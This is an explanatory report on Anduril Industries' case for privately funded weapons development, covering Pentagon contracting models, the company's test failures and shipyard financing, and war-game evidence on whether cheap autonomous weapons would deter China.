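# Anduril's "Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy": the case for privately funded weapons, and its critics

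## How the Pentagon buys weapons, and what Anduril says is wrong with it

Anduril Industries is an American company that makes drones, missiles, robotic submarines and the software that runs them. In 2022 it published a manifesto, "Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy", about how the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration renamed the Department of War in 2025) buys weapons. In the manifesto and later statements, Anduril argues that the buying system rewards slow and costly development, and that the United States could arm itself faster if companies designed weapons with their own money and sold the finished product. Its concern is a war with China.

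*Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy* takes its title from Franklin Roosevelt, who said in a radio address in December 1940 that the United States must be "the great arsenal of democracy" and supply the countries fighting Nazi Germany. Roosevelt's arsenal was largely a government project. In *Industry Perspectives on Defense Innovation and Deterrence*, Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf (2023), told a House subcommittee that the country could not build one that way again, with huge new agencies, unlimited money or "centralized industrial policy". He wanted the Pentagon to rely on markets.

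### From requirement to production

To buy a new cruise missile, a military service first writes a requirement, a document that sets the missile's range, warhead, accuracy and other features. For years, a joint review then had to approve the requirement, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has abolished that review, as Bernice Yeung reports in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*. The missile next needs its own line in the budget, which planners draft roughly two years before the money can arrive and Congress votes on every year. Officials then invite bids and judge them largely on paper, by the proposed design, the estimated cost and the bidder's earlier work. The winner signs a development contract and spends years designing and testing the missile. If the tests go well and the budget has room, the company gets a production contract, and it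 starts to receive large, steady payments only at that stage.

A company that signs a contract directly with the Pentagon is called a prime contractor, or prime, and hires subcontractors. "The primes" usually means the Big Five: Lockheed Martin, RTX (formerly Raytheon), General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. Together they receive about a third of the money the Pentagon commits to contracts each year.

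The type of contract determines who pays for cost overruns. Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee. Suppose both sides expect a job to cost $100 million and agree on a fee of $8 million. If the work costs $130 million, the government pays $138 million and the contractor still earns its fee. Under a fixed-price contract for $108 million, the contractor would lose $22 million on the same overrun, but it would make $18 million if it did the job for $90 million.

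The Pentagon usually uses cost-plus contracts for development because nobody can predict what an untried design will cost. Fixed prices are common once the design has settled, which Anduril's executives tend to leave out. Its president, Christian Brose, told the columnist Ross Douthat (2026), in *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century*, that under the traditional arrangement the taxpayer pays for a company's facilities, staff and overruns. That is a fair description of much development work, but it fits many production contracts poorly.

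New suppliers can also wait months or years between a successful prototype and a production contract, and many young companies run out of money in that time. People in the industry call this gap the "valley of death." The Pentagon can shorten it with an Other Transaction agreement, which is exempt from most standard contracting rules. Since 2016, the Pentagon has been able to move a successful prototype under such an agreement into production without a second competition.

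### The company and its statements

Palmer Luckey was known for the Oculus virtual-reality headset. Trae Stephens was an investor at the venture capital firm Founders Fund and had worked at the data company Palantir. According to Arena's *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal*, the two had talked for years about a real version of Stark Industries, the weapons firm in the Iron Man films, that would develop products in-house and sell them off the shelf. They founded Anduril in 2017 with Schimpf, Joseph Chen and Matt Grimm, and named it after a sword in *The Lord of the Rings*. Its products share a software platform, Lattice, which combines sensor data and runs the company's autonomous vehicles and weapons. Revenue reached $2.2 billion in 2025, and in May 2026 investors put in another $5 billion at a valuation of $61 billion.

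The policy Anduril recommends to Congress is also the business plan it started with, five years before the manifesto. This is a reason to want evidence from people who don't sell weapons, though it doesn't count against the argument itself.

The 2022 manifesto was mostly about software and purchasing rules. Anduril asked the Pentagon to give prime contracts to software companies, to judge competitors on working products, to demand fewer rights over vendors' data and code, and to loosen contracting timelines so that companies could survive the valley of death. By the time Schimpf testified in September 2023, the emphasis had moved to production orders. He credited Congress with largely solving the "front door" problem, meaning that a new company could now get money for research or a prototype quite easily, but it still could not easily get a large production order.

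In August 2024 Anduril published a second manifesto, *Rebuild the Arsenal*, along with its plan for a giant factory called Arsenal. Brose (2024) gave Congress nearly the same text that December in *Rebuilding the Arsenal of Democracy*. In both, the company blames the design of the weapons. American forces depend on what Anduril calls exquisite systems, which are highly capable but expensive, slow to build and few in number. Brose argued that no improvement in the factory can make a Tomahawk missile or an F-35 fighter easy to mass-produce, because the difficulty lies in the original design. Anduril says it puts ease of manufacture first when it designs weapons. For an Air Force test vehicle, it replaced the usual composite airframe process with one used to make fiberglass bathtubs, so that bathtub makers could become missile suppliers. The company was still making this kind of argument in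 October 2026, when Luckey imagined missiles made in car factories, as Terrill (2026) reported in *Anduril’s Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground battles*.

Brose cited the Pentagon's plan to buy just 34 Tomahawks in fiscal year 2024 as evidence of weak production. But Stephens, in the Arena interview, put Tomahawk production at a few hundred a year. The small order therefore looks at least partly like the Pentagon's choice, and a simpler missile would not have changed it.

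### McNamara and the five failings

Anduril traces the problem to Robert McNamara, who left the presidency of Ford to become defense secretary in 1961. He introduced the Planning, Programming, and Budgeting System, under which the services plan several years ahead, divide the plan into programs and request money for each program. The Pentagon still uses the system, now called Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution. In a passage quoted in *Anduril releases mission document*, a post on the procurement blog Acquisition Talk, Anduril calls it arguably the most influential defense reform ever. The company writes that McNamara wanted efficiency and predictability, and could prioritize them because he did not expect the Soviet Union to out-invent the United States. On this view, the Pentagon's process was designed for a slow-moving rival and is poorly suited to the faster one it faces now.

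Anduril's historical argument is weaker than its complaint about how the Pentagon buys weapons. Stephens himself credits Cold War defense research with GPS and the internet, and work on both began after McNamara's system was in place, so the budget process alone cannot have stopped the Pentagon from inventing things.

Anduril then lists five sources of failure, which its later testimonies help to fill in:

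- Adherence to a long bureaucratic process. Brose told Congress that development often takes a decade or more.
- Onerous specifications. New programs come along so rarely that officials load each one with every requirement they can think of, for fear of missing the only chance in a generation. Contractors then build to the list, whether or not a simpler machine would do the job.
- Little internal research. Taxpayers fund nearly all development, so an established contractor has small reason to invent anything before someone orders it.
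- Proposals over performance. Schimpf complained of "white paper submissions featuring familiar contestants and derivative wares" and asked for "bake-offs" between real products.
- Tolerance of prolonged failure. Stephens's example is Boeing, with its Orca robotic submarine and its replacement for Air Force One. He wonders whether the $20 billion contract for the F-47 fighter was partly a bailout, though he offers little beyond the timing to support it.

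Anduril has since faced a version of the last charge itself. Reuters and the *Wall Street Journal* reported security issues and performance shortfalls in its systems, and the company replied in late 2025 with an essay, "How Defense Technology Actually Gets Built". The newsletter Defense Tech Signals seems right to argue, in *The Arsenal Isn't Ready Yet*, that failed tests are a normal part of development, but that a company cannot market a weapon as ready for battle and then excuse its faults as those of a prototype.

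In 2022, Anduril blamed McNamara's budgeting but proposed very little to change it. Acquisition Talk noticed this at the time and suggested letting officials move money between related projects. Congress has since taken a step in that direction by making Pentagon buyers responsible for portfolios of projects.

### The Last Supper, and the wars that followed

Other critics of the Pentagon start the story thirty years later. In the fall of 1993 William Perry, then deputy defense secretary, invited about two dozen defense executives to dinner and told them to expect deep cuts now that the Cold War was over, and to plan for "a new low plateau". The industry remembers the evening as the Last Supper. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, opened his 2024 manifesto with the dinner and blames the mergers that followed for the decline of the defense industrial base (the companies, factories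 and workers that supply the military).

A chart in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, based on figures from the Commission on the Future of the United States Aerospace Industry, shows more than 75 firms merging into today's Big Five over two decades. The chart counts companies that merged, so it gives little idea of how many had ever bid against each other for the same weapon.

Yeung sets Sankar's explanation beside a different one from Erin Dumbacher, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and a former Pentagon adviser. Dumbacher thinks the Pentagon fell behind on new technology mainly because it was occupied with Iraq and Afghanistan. Those wars and the equipment they needed took "huge percentages of the defense budget." She also disputes that the department had stopped trying, and describes a "slow build" of modernization efforts under many administrations. The timing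 of events partly supports her. On September 10, 2001, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld declared war on the Pentagon's bureaucracy and promised to bring in private-sector expertise. The next day's attacks gave the department other priorities.

When roadside bombs were killing soldiers in Iraq, the Pentagon quickly fielded large numbers of a new armored truck, the Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicle. Dumbacher's side can cite the truck as evidence that the system moves when leaders care, though Anduril's side can reply that Robert Gates, then the defense secretary, had to bypass the normal process to get it.

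The figures Brose gave Douthat are stronger evidence. Over ten years, he said, spending on Patriots, Tomahawks and similar munitions roughly tripled, while production rose by amounts such as 14 or 23 percent. He named no source, and some of that money may have gone into capacity that is not yet producing. But if he is roughly right, neglect cannot be the whole explanation, because production mostly failed to recover when funding did. If distraction was the main cause, the existing contractors could recover with steady orders and some patience, but if the cause lies in the contracts and the designs, giving the same companies more money will add little production.

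### From private capital to deterrence

Put together, Anduril's statements amount to a chain in which each step depends on the one before:

1. Private capital. Investors pay for a weapon's design and testing.
2. Finished products. The company brings the Pentagon a working weapon where others bring a proposal.
3. Open competitions. Rival products face each other in trials, and the Pentagon reruns the contest often enough that the winner cannot relax.
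4. Large production orders. A substantial contract follows quickly, which repays the investors and attracts more of them.
5. Mass. Factories turn out cheap autonomous weapons in quantity. Anduril's goal for Arsenal-1, its plant in Ohio, is tens of thousands a year.
6. Deterrence. China's leaders conclude that the United States could replace its losses through a long war, and do not start one.

Anduril can raise money and build prototypes by itself, but only the Pentagon and Congress can hold competitions and place orders. Whether the weapons deter China depends on Beijing. *Anduril*, an article in the business newsletter Not Boring, describes the company as a series of nested bets, one of which is that the Pentagon will move away from the budgeting system it inherited from McNamara.

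In his testimony, Schimpf accepted that the country needs some exquisite systems and said there would never be a true market for aircraft carriers. He wanted markets for things like sensors, air defenses and munitions. Brose testified in 2024 about "supplementing our current force" and in 2026 about a "high-low mix". Some of Anduril's admirers go much further and read its criticism of Pentagon buying as a plan to get rid of the primes. SOFREP, a military news site, warns that "Big Defense" could go the way of Sears, the failed department store. Anduril could still take other business from the primes while leaving them the aircraft carriers, and The Generalist describes it as wanting to be a true competitor to the Big Five.

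In 2026 Anduril moved somewhat away from its original approach. When Douthat asked in May whether the company builds its weapons before it has a contract, Brose answered "In part." He said that as Anduril has grown, it has also made other kinds of bets, including contracts under which it builds weapons in volume and pays for any cost overruns itself.

Then in October Anduril and the White House announced Arsenal-2, a shipyard near Baltimore that will make parts for Virginia-class attack submarines. Harper (2026), in *White House, Anduril announce plans for new ‘software-defined’ shipyard*, reports a Navy contract worth up to $2.9 billion alongside $3.7 billion of Anduril's own money, with first operations in 2030. Newport News Shipbuilding and General Dynamics' Electric Boat will do the final assembly. Nuclear submarines are among the most exquisite weapons, and in 2024 Brose had cited the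 country's output of one or two a year as a symptom of the problem. Anduril still plans to apply its manufacturing idea by breaking skilled jobs into simpler ones that more workers can learn. But the Navy is now paying for much of the work before any product exists. Williams (2026), in *Anduril wades into traditional shipbuilding arena with major submarine play*, reports that President Trump also said the government will hold about 40 percent of the yard. That stake is hard to reconcile with what Schimpf told Congress about industrial policy three years earlier.

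## Should companies develop weapons with their own money?

The shipyard departs from Anduril's stated preference for building a product with its own money before selling it. The company took that approach early on at the Mexican border. According to an insider's account in Colossus, a business magazine, it built a makeshift surveillance tower at its own expense, with many of the parts from Home Depot. The tower helped agents intercept nearly 1,000 pounds of marijuana before Customs and Border Protection had committed any money, and the agency then gave Anduril a pilot program.

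Anduril thinks most weapons would improve if companies developed them with their own money before selling them. A company that pays for its own design can start from the military problem and drop any feature that costs more than it is worth. Acquisition Talk, summarizing the 2022 manifesto, calls this "Building to the Mission, Not to Spec". Because the company pays for every extra month of engineering, it also has a reason to work fast, and it should give up on a bad idea sooner than a contractor whose bills the government is paying. Luckey also argues, as Host reports in *Anduril's Luckey seeks to break the Pentagon's cost-plus contracting model*, that the Pentagon probably isn't paying anyone to build a technology it believes impossible, so a company has to build it first.

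Luckey's estimate of the savings is much less convincing. He believes Anduril will save taxpayers hundreds of billions of dollars a year, according to Built In's *Anduril’s AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever*. For fiscal 2025 the Pentagon requested about $310 billion to develop and buy all its weapons and equipment, so saving even $200 billion would cut that by nearly two-thirds.

### Contests that end in an order

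Companies will not keep risking their own money unless they expect someone to buy what they develop, so Anduril wants the Pentagon to change how it chooses winners. In his written testimony to the House subcommittee, *Statement of Brian Schimpf* (2023), Schimpf proposed contests that test whether each vendor can solve a pressing operational problem. For example, officials choosing a defense against small drones might fly drones over a test range and count how many each entrant stopped.

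The winner should immediately get a meaningful contract. If the prize is another study or a few more prototypes, the company has spent its money and is still in the valley of death. Schimpf also wanted the officials running a contest to be able to move resources quickly to whatever worked, which is hard when planners drafted the budget two years earlier. He suggested judging the whole effort by how many contests produced useful weapons and how quickly.

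Anduril also wants the Pentagon to reopen large programs to new bidders frequently. Otherwise, a company that wins a thirty-year program may never face a rival again. But this conflicts with Anduril's request for large orders, since a company that could lose the next contest can't count on selling enough to recover its investment.

### The arithmetic of the two models

A hypothetical cost-plus contract to develop a drone has an estimated cost of $100 million and a fixed fee of $8 million. If the work ends up costing $150 million, the government pays $158 million. The fee stays the same, so the contractor's profit falls from 8 percent of cost to about 5 percent.

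US law forbids contracts that pay a contractor a percentage of whatever it spends, though people often assume that cost-plus contracts work this way. At 8 percent, such a contract would have raised the fee to $12 million. Congress banned these contracts in the 1940s, with the waste of the First World War in mind. The law also caps a fixed fee at 15 percent of the estimated cost for research and development, and at 10 percent for most other work.

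The incentive to spend is less direct. The overrun brings the contractor another $50 million in revenue, which keeps its engineers employed and helps pay for its buildings. It can also raise the price of later contracts, because officials base that price partly on past costs. If each drone has cost $1 million to build and officials allow a 10 percent profit, the contractor makes $100,000 per drone. If it cuts the cost to $700,000, its profit under the next contract drops to $70,000 per drone. Luckey's complaint that the system often penalizes efficiency is fair in this sense, although some cost-plus contracts pay a higher fee when costs come in low.

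Suppose another company develops the same drone with $100 million from its investors. It sells each drone for $0.4 million more than it costs to make.

| Drones sold | Earnings above production cost | Result after development |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $40 million | $60 million loss |
| 250 | $100 million | Breaks even |
| 500 | $200 million | $100 million profit |
| 1,000 | $400 million | $300 million profit |

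An order for 100 drones would be a success for most young weapons companies, but this company would lose $60 million on it, so Anduril's model needs large orders. The break-even point is higher than 250 drones because some products never find a buyer. If half of them fail, each success has to recover $200 million, which takes 500 drones, and investors will want a return on top of that.

Taxpayers face a different risk, because nothing forces the company to lower its price once it has recovered its $100 million. After buying 1,000 drones, the government would have paid $400 million above production cost. Under the cost-plus contract, it would have paid $158 million for development, including the overrun, and perhaps another $100 million in profit on production. Self-funding therefore protects taxpayers best when a product fails or sells modestly. On a long production run, the government pays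 less only if the self-funded drone is cheaper to make or a rival forces the price down. Frequent recompetition could lower the price, but it would also increase the risk for investors.

Weapons that companies began with their own money have both failed and succeeded. In the early 1980s Northrop spent more than $1 billion of its own money on a fighter, the F-20 Tigershark, and never sold one. General Atomics also used its own money to begin developing a larger version of its Predator drone, and the Air Force bought hundreds of them as the MQ-9 Reaper.

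### Boeing's tanker

Companies have borne the cost of developing complex weapons before, and some have regretted it. In 2011 Boeing agreed to turn the 767 airliner into a refueling tanker, the KC-46, under a contract that capped what the government would pay for development at about $4.9 billion. Boeing has since recorded losses of more than $7 billion on the program. Taxpayers avoided most of the overrun, but the Air Force got the tankers late, and the camera system for guiding the refueling boom was faulty and took Boeing years to redesign. In 2023 Boeing's finance chief said the company did not intend to sign any more fixed-price development contracts.

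Air Force One is a similar case. Stephens cites it as an example of the Pentagon tolerating failure, but Boeing is building the new planes at a fixed price and has lost more than $2 billion on them, so cost-plus incentives can't explain their delay.

Anduril can reply that Boeing set its price before it had built the plane, and that the Air Force had written the requirements. A company that funds its own development can wait to set a price until it knows what the product costs. This is a good answer for small drones and simple missiles, but a weaker one for a weapon that no company can finish alone, such as a combat jet that has to carry secret equipment and fly alongside Air Force fighters.

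Anduril is also starting to take on much of the same risk as Boeing. Under the contracts Brose described to Douthat, the company builds in volume and absorbs any cost overruns, but unlike Boeing, it has no airliner business to cover the losses. If it ran short of money partway through, the Pentagon might have to choose between rescuing the company and losing the weapon.

### Hidden margins

A fixed price can also hide how much the seller is making. When a company sells to the Pentagon without competition, the law generally requires it to provide certified cost data on larger contracts, but commercial products are exempt. Sacra's *Anduril, SpaceX, and the American dynamism GTM playbook*, a report for investors, puts margins at product-based defense companies as high as 50 percent, compared with 10 percent at Lockheed Martin. The comparison is rough, because a product company has to recover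 its development costs from its margin, while the government usually pays Lockheed for development separately. But without cost data, officials can't tell when a product company has recovered its investment.

Companies can overcharge when officials lack cost data. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general examined 47 spare parts from TransDigm, an aircraft-parts maker that had sold most of them through contracts too small to require such data. The inspector general found excess profit on 46 of the parts, and TransDigm agreed to repay $16.1 million.

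Schimpf answers that more companies in the market will increase price competition. That should work for rocket motors or simple drones, where several firms can offer something similar. It works less well after the military has trained its people on one company's system and connected its other equipment to it, because switching then costs far more than the price difference.

### Public money in private factories

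Some of the capital behind Anduril's factories comes from the government. Only two large domestic suppliers made solid rocket motors, which power most American missiles, when Anduril entered the business. The Pentagon gave the company $14.3 million in December 2024 and $43.7 million in October 2025 to expand its Mississippi plant. The money came through the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government pay for industrial capacity. ASDNews' *Anduril expands rocket motor production* (2026), which reproduces a company announcement, lists $75 million of Anduril's own money alongside these awards.

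In the month of the first award, Brose told a House committee that Anduril was "spending our own money" and named the rocket motors among its investments (*Opening Statement of Christian Brose*, 2024). His claim is true but incomplete, since the two awards make up more than 40 percent of the combined $133 million. The government has a good reason to want a third supplier whether or not Anduril's investors do well. But a grant pays for capacity in advance, which Anduril says private capital should do.

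The Baltimore shipyard is harder to classify. The Navy's part is a contract worth up to $2.9 billion. According to Anduril's account in *Anduril, US Navy invest $6.6 billion to boost submarine parts production* (Gomes and Tiwary, 2026), the payments depend on production and the company carries most of the risk of failing to deliver. Brose called it "the government buying the results". If so, the $2.9 billion is revenue for finished parts rather than public capital, although much depends on what counts as a result under the contract.

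Anduril will begin the work in California, where it is fitting out a 160,000-square-foot plant to make torpedo tubes and other components, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anduril to build $3.7bn Baltimore shipyard for Navy submarine parts*. The company can therefore show some results well before the Maryland yard opens in 2030.

Maryland and Baltimore County have offered to match up to 13 percent of Anduril's investment, or about $481 million, if local legislators approve. President Trump has also promised taxpayers a 40 percent stake, but gCaptain's *New Maryland Defense Shipyard Gets $6.6 Billion Commitment and Trump Visit* (2026) notes that he did not say how the ownership would work. A large part of the yard's capital will be public if the federal government pays for the stake, but if Anduril gives it up in return for the contract, the private investors are in effect paying for a guaranteed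 customer.

Having that customer is the biggest difference from the border tower. Northrop built the F-20 without knowing whether anyone would buy it, while Anduril has a buyer for its Baltimore parts years before the yard opens, though it may still fail to make them on time or within budget. This is probably a sensible way to pay for a submarine-parts factory, which has no other customers, but it is much closer to ordinary defense contracting than to the model in the manifesto.

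### Revenue and losses

Private investors have still carried most of the cost so far. Anduril told prospective investors that it expected revenue of about $4.3 billion in 2026, roughly twice the 2025 figure, and an operating loss of $1.2 billion, according to confidential figures seen by The Information. The loss would be nearly 50% larger than in 2025, which implies a 2025 loss of a little over $800 million. Anduril did not expect a profit until 2030, even on an adjusted measure that leaves out interest, taxes and depreciation.

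Anduril made these forecasts while raising money, but they are the best figures available. If the company lost $1.2 billion a year, the $5 billion from its May 2026 round would last about four years, but it has since committed $3.7 billion to Baltimore.

In October Anduril opened a $1.3 billion sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $90 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*), about 21 times its forecast revenue for the year. Investors who pay that price are counting on very large sales at healthy margins, and the main customer is the Pentagon. In Anduril's early years, Luckey told an audience that he wanted to save taxpayers hundreds of billions of dollars while making tens of billions a year, according to Host. Anduril can do both only if its weapons turn out to be far cheaper than the ones they replace.

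### Failures in tests and in Ukraine

Privately funded weapons also have to work. Two press investigations in November 2025, The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) and one by Reuters, prompted Anduril's essay on how defense technology gets built. Reuters interviewed more than a dozen people, including former employees, military officials and people working with drones in Ukraine, and described a gap between Anduril's claims of battlefield readiness and the performance of some of its drones.

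Several of the failures happened in American tests. In May 2025 more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice shut themselves down after they failed to follow instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. That summer a mechanical problem damaged the engine of Fury, Anduril's uncrewed fighter jet, before a planned test flight. In August a test of Anvil, a drone that intercepts other drones, started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. In November two Altius drones, which can scout or carry explosives, crashed during Air Force tests, one after falling about 8,000 feet.

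The reports from Ukraine are more serious. Anduril's Ghost, a small reconnaissance helicopter, struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation. Soldiers from Ukraine's security service found that Altius drones crashed and missed their targets. These problems led Ukrainian forces to stop using Altius in 2024, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. Ukraine had received around 100 Altius drones in 2023 under a $40 million contract, or about $400,000 each if the contract covered nothing else. Other Western drones had little effect there either. A Ukrainian minister said 96 percent of the million drones sent to the front in 2024 were Ukrainian-made.

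Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* quotes the essay, in which Anduril said that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year and that "we do fail … a lot". Anduril blamed the drone boats' trouble on a software fault, which it fixed before testing resumed. It also complained of factual errors and hinted that the stories had a common source. The title of Semafor's *Anduril CEO incumbent defense contractors are fighting dirty* suggests that Schimpf has more openly blamed established contractors for such scrutiny. The stories could be true even if rivals supplied them, and Anduril's essay confirmed several of the incidents.

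In *Yes, blowing shit up is how we build*, Madeline Hart, who wrote a book with Palantir's Shyam Sankar, defended Anduril by arguing that an explosion on the test range is better than one on the battlefield. Her argument is a good defense of the Fury and Anvil tests, but not of Altius, which failed when soldiers used it in war.

Anduril's account of its Ghost drone is a better argument for self-funding. The company says it kept engineers in Ukraine almost continuously and paid for them from its own research budget. After they watched the drone struggle, Anduril redesigned it as Ghost X, which it says later met new standards in American tests against jamming. A contractor working to a government specification might have waited months for permission to change the design. Ghost X has had trouble too, including a fall during Army training in Germany in January 2025, but Anduril says soldiers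 flew it successfully later in the same exercise. By Anduril's count, 13 Army units flew the aircraft for more than 1,200 hours in a year. The company also claims that one brigade performed "300 percent more effectively" with Ghost X than units without it, but that figure means little unless Anduril explains how it measured effectiveness.

Since then, most of the public news has concerned orders and milestones. Fury did fly by the end of 2025, and Schimpf listed it among the company's achievements for investors in May 2026, according to Washington Technology's *Anduril hauls in $5B for Series H round* (2026). That month, the Pentagon also reached an agreement with Anduril and three other companies for roughly 10,000 cheaper hypersonic missiles over three years. The model needs orders on that scale to break even, but they are weak evidence of performance, because the Pentagon has often ordered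 weapons that later disappointed it.

### What would settle the matter

Two robotic submarines offer a rough comparison. Anduril and the Australian government shared the cost of developing Ghost Shark from 2022, and in 2025 Australia ordered a fleet for A$1.7 billion. Boeing's Orca, which the US Navy ordered in 2019, was at least three years late and 64 percent over its original cost estimate by 2022, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The comparison favors Anduril, but Orca is a much larger vessel, and Australian taxpayers helped pay for Ghost Shark's design.

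A proper test would compare self-funded weapons with cost-plus weapons that do the same job. Auditors would add up everything the government paid for each, including grants, repairs and upgrades, and divide the total by the number of weapons that passed the same independent trials. They would also need to include failures, because taxpayers have already paid for the work done on a cost-plus program when Congress cancels it, but they pay little or nothing for a self-funded product that nobody buys. Anduril's model may do best on this part of the comparison, which a study of successful weapons alone would miss.

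The Pentagon can't easily run such a study if it buys the weapons as commercial products and never sees the seller's costs. Luckey has said that Anduril will certainly go public at some point, and it would then have to publish audited accounts. Those would show its overall margin but probably not its profit on a particular missile. To learn that, the Pentagon would have to make cost reporting a condition of its large orders, and it has the most bargaining power before it places them.

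## Would large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons deter China?

Anduril wants weapons to be cheap mainly so that the United States can own far more of them. A country deters an attack when its opponent expects to fail, or to lose more than it could gain. Anduril worries most about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Brose gave the fullest version of the company's case to a House committee in December 2024.

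Brose argues that after the Cold War, American leaders could no longer imagine losing large numbers of ships and aircraft, so they bought a few superb ones that nobody could quickly replace. China then built a military designed to destroy them. American factories would struggle to make up the losses, because the Pentagon buys so little in peacetime. Its budget request for fiscal 2024 included 118 Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles (LRASMs), 125 Standard Missile 6 interceptors, 39 Standard Missile 3s and 34 Tomahawks. The largest order was for 550 JASSM-ERs, missiles that aircraft fire at targets on land. Brose told the committee that, according to years of war games, the military would run out of critical munitions in less than a week. China has more than 200 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States.

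He concludes that the American inventory is "literally missing a zero". He thinks existing designs need too much money, time and specialized labor for anyone to build ten times as many weapons this decade, so the extra weapons have to be cheap, autonomous and easy to build. The war games matter much more to this argument than the shipbuilding figure, which adds little because most of China's yards build cargo ships.

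### What the war games found

The claim about running out in a week goes back to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) describe a war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026, which they ran 24 times. Fixed rules based on past battles and weapons data decided the results of combat. In the main scenario, Taiwan kept fighting, and American forces joined the war quickly and could fly from bases in Japan.

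The LRASMs ran out within the first few days in every scenario, but the stock of JASSMs, about 6,500 of all versions, did not run low until the third or fourth week. CSIS's *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment* says that the United States would run out of "some munitions" in less than a week, but Brose repeated the claim without the word "some".

He also cited games run for the committee. In April 2023 its members played one organized by the Center for a New American Security, another think tank. American forces used up their long-range anti-ship missiles in three days and would have run out of land-attack missiles in 10 to 14, according to *Bad Blood* (Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick, 2023). The members played the game only once. They stopped after six simulated days, so the land-attack figure is a projection.

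The small Tomahawk order hardly affected the CSIS games. Cancian, Cancian and colleagues told the same committee in *Conflict in the Western Pacific and the Defense Industrial Base* that players fired few Tomahawks because the ships that carry them stayed mostly out of range until the fourth week.

Brose also left out that the invasion failed in most runs. But the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers, 10 to 20 other large warships and hundreds of aircraft. Cancian and colleagues still made buying more anti-ship missiles their top weapons priority, and one of their variations comes close to testing the effect of adding the missing zero. They expected the United States to have only about 450 LRASMs in 2026 but thousands of JASSM-ERs, and they weren't sure whether a JASSM-ER could hit a ship at sea. When they assumed it could, American strategy became "an almost uncomplicated exercise",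 because bombers could cripple the Chinese fleet from a distance. Otherwise, aircraft had to fly closer and China shot down more of them.

This is good evidence for Brose's view that numbers matter, but it doesn't show that the country needs a new kind of weapon. Lockheed Martin builds the LRASM and the JASSM on the same production line, and the two missiles are 70 percent alike. For fiscal 2023, the Pentagon planned to buy 581 JASSMs and 88 LRASMs, a balance that Cancian and colleagues called "backward". Buying more LRASMs and fewer JASSMs would have given the Pentagon several times as many anti-ship missiles without any new design.

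### Designing for the factory

Anduril's production method begins with software. Brose argues that because the company's Lattice software runs all its products, engineers can swap a radio or a sensor without redesigning the rest, and can accept cheaper hardware. A traditional air defense unit has a few trained operators and a few expensive radars. If software combines the readings, the military can instead spread many cheap sensors over a wider area.

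The company also favors commercial parts and jobs that ordinary workers can learn. The Enterprise Test Vehicle, the experimental Air Force missile with the bathtub-style airframe, has a fuel tank made by a casting process used for large toys. Fury has simplified landing gear, and workers join its parts with mechanical fasteners instead of complex bonding. Brose compares it to store-bought furniture. About 94 percent of Fury's components are commercially available and it flies on a business-jet engine, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins*. Fury's production line started without automation. Cushman reports in *Anduril looks to commercial industry as it aims to scale* that Anduril also avoids fixed cranes and test rigs so that it can rearrange the floor for another product.

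Brose's model for making cheap weapons in large numbers is Tesla. He told Congress that a single Tesla plant makes 4,000 to 5,000 cars a week at $37,000 each, while Lockheed's full production rate for the JASSM-ER missile is 525 a year at $1.35 million each. By those figures, the plant makes roughly 400 to 500 times as many cars a year as Lockheed makes missiles, and each missile costs about 36 times as much as a car.

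The comparison leaves out demand. Tesla can sell more than 200,000 cars a year from one plant, while Lockheed has one main customer, which orders a few hundred missiles. Lockheed scheduled 396 JASSM-ERs for 2026 but could make as many as 860 if the line made nothing else, the Denver Gazette reported. A carmaker with orders for 525 cars a year would have very high costs too. The missile also has to work after up to 20 years in storage, and then carry 1,000 pounds of payload past an enemy's air defenses.

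### Range, payload and survival

A better comparison is between the JASSM and the cheap weapons that might supplement it. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* gives a recent JASSM price of $2.6 million and puts the LUCAS, an American copy of Iran's Shahed attack drone, at $35,000. Taiwan's state weapons developer has estimated that it could build Anduril's Barracuda-500, a small cruise missile closely related to the Enterprise Test Vehicle, for about $216,000.

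| Weapon | Price | Payload | Price per 1,000 pounds of payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASSM | $2.6 million | 1,000 pounds | $2.6 million |
| Barracuda-500 | about $216,000 | about 100 pounds | about $2.2 million |
| LUCAS | $35,000 | 40 pounds | $875,000 |

Per pound of payload, the Barracuda is only a little cheaper than the JASSM. If China shot down a much larger share of Barracudas than of JASSMs, the saving would disappear. The LUCAS would still deliver explosives more cheaply than the JASSM if only half as many got through. But its 40-pound warhead is unlikely to sink a large ship, no matter how many hit.

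The Pentagon can buy 12 Barracudas for the price of one JASSM. China has to stop each one separately, and each one that gets through can hit a different radar or truck. Pettyjohn and colleagues recommend this kind of attack, in salvos large enough to overwhelm China's air defenses, and think the Pentagon should stop planning on one missile per target.

Distance is a harder problem for the smallest drones. The quadcopters that dominate the front in Ukraine fly about 20 miles, while the Taiwan Strait is roughly 100 miles across and Guam is more than 1,700 miles from Taiwan. Brose accepts this and calls for larger autonomous weapons, but longer range and bigger payloads raise the price.

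Seth Jones, who heads defense research at CSIS, thinks the United States and Taiwan need hundreds of thousands of cheap drones. But he writes in CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* that "drones are not sufficient", because most of them lack the speed, sensors and striking power of a modern fighter. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, sees a similarly limited role for drones. He wants to use them to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" for a month, to buy time for everything else.

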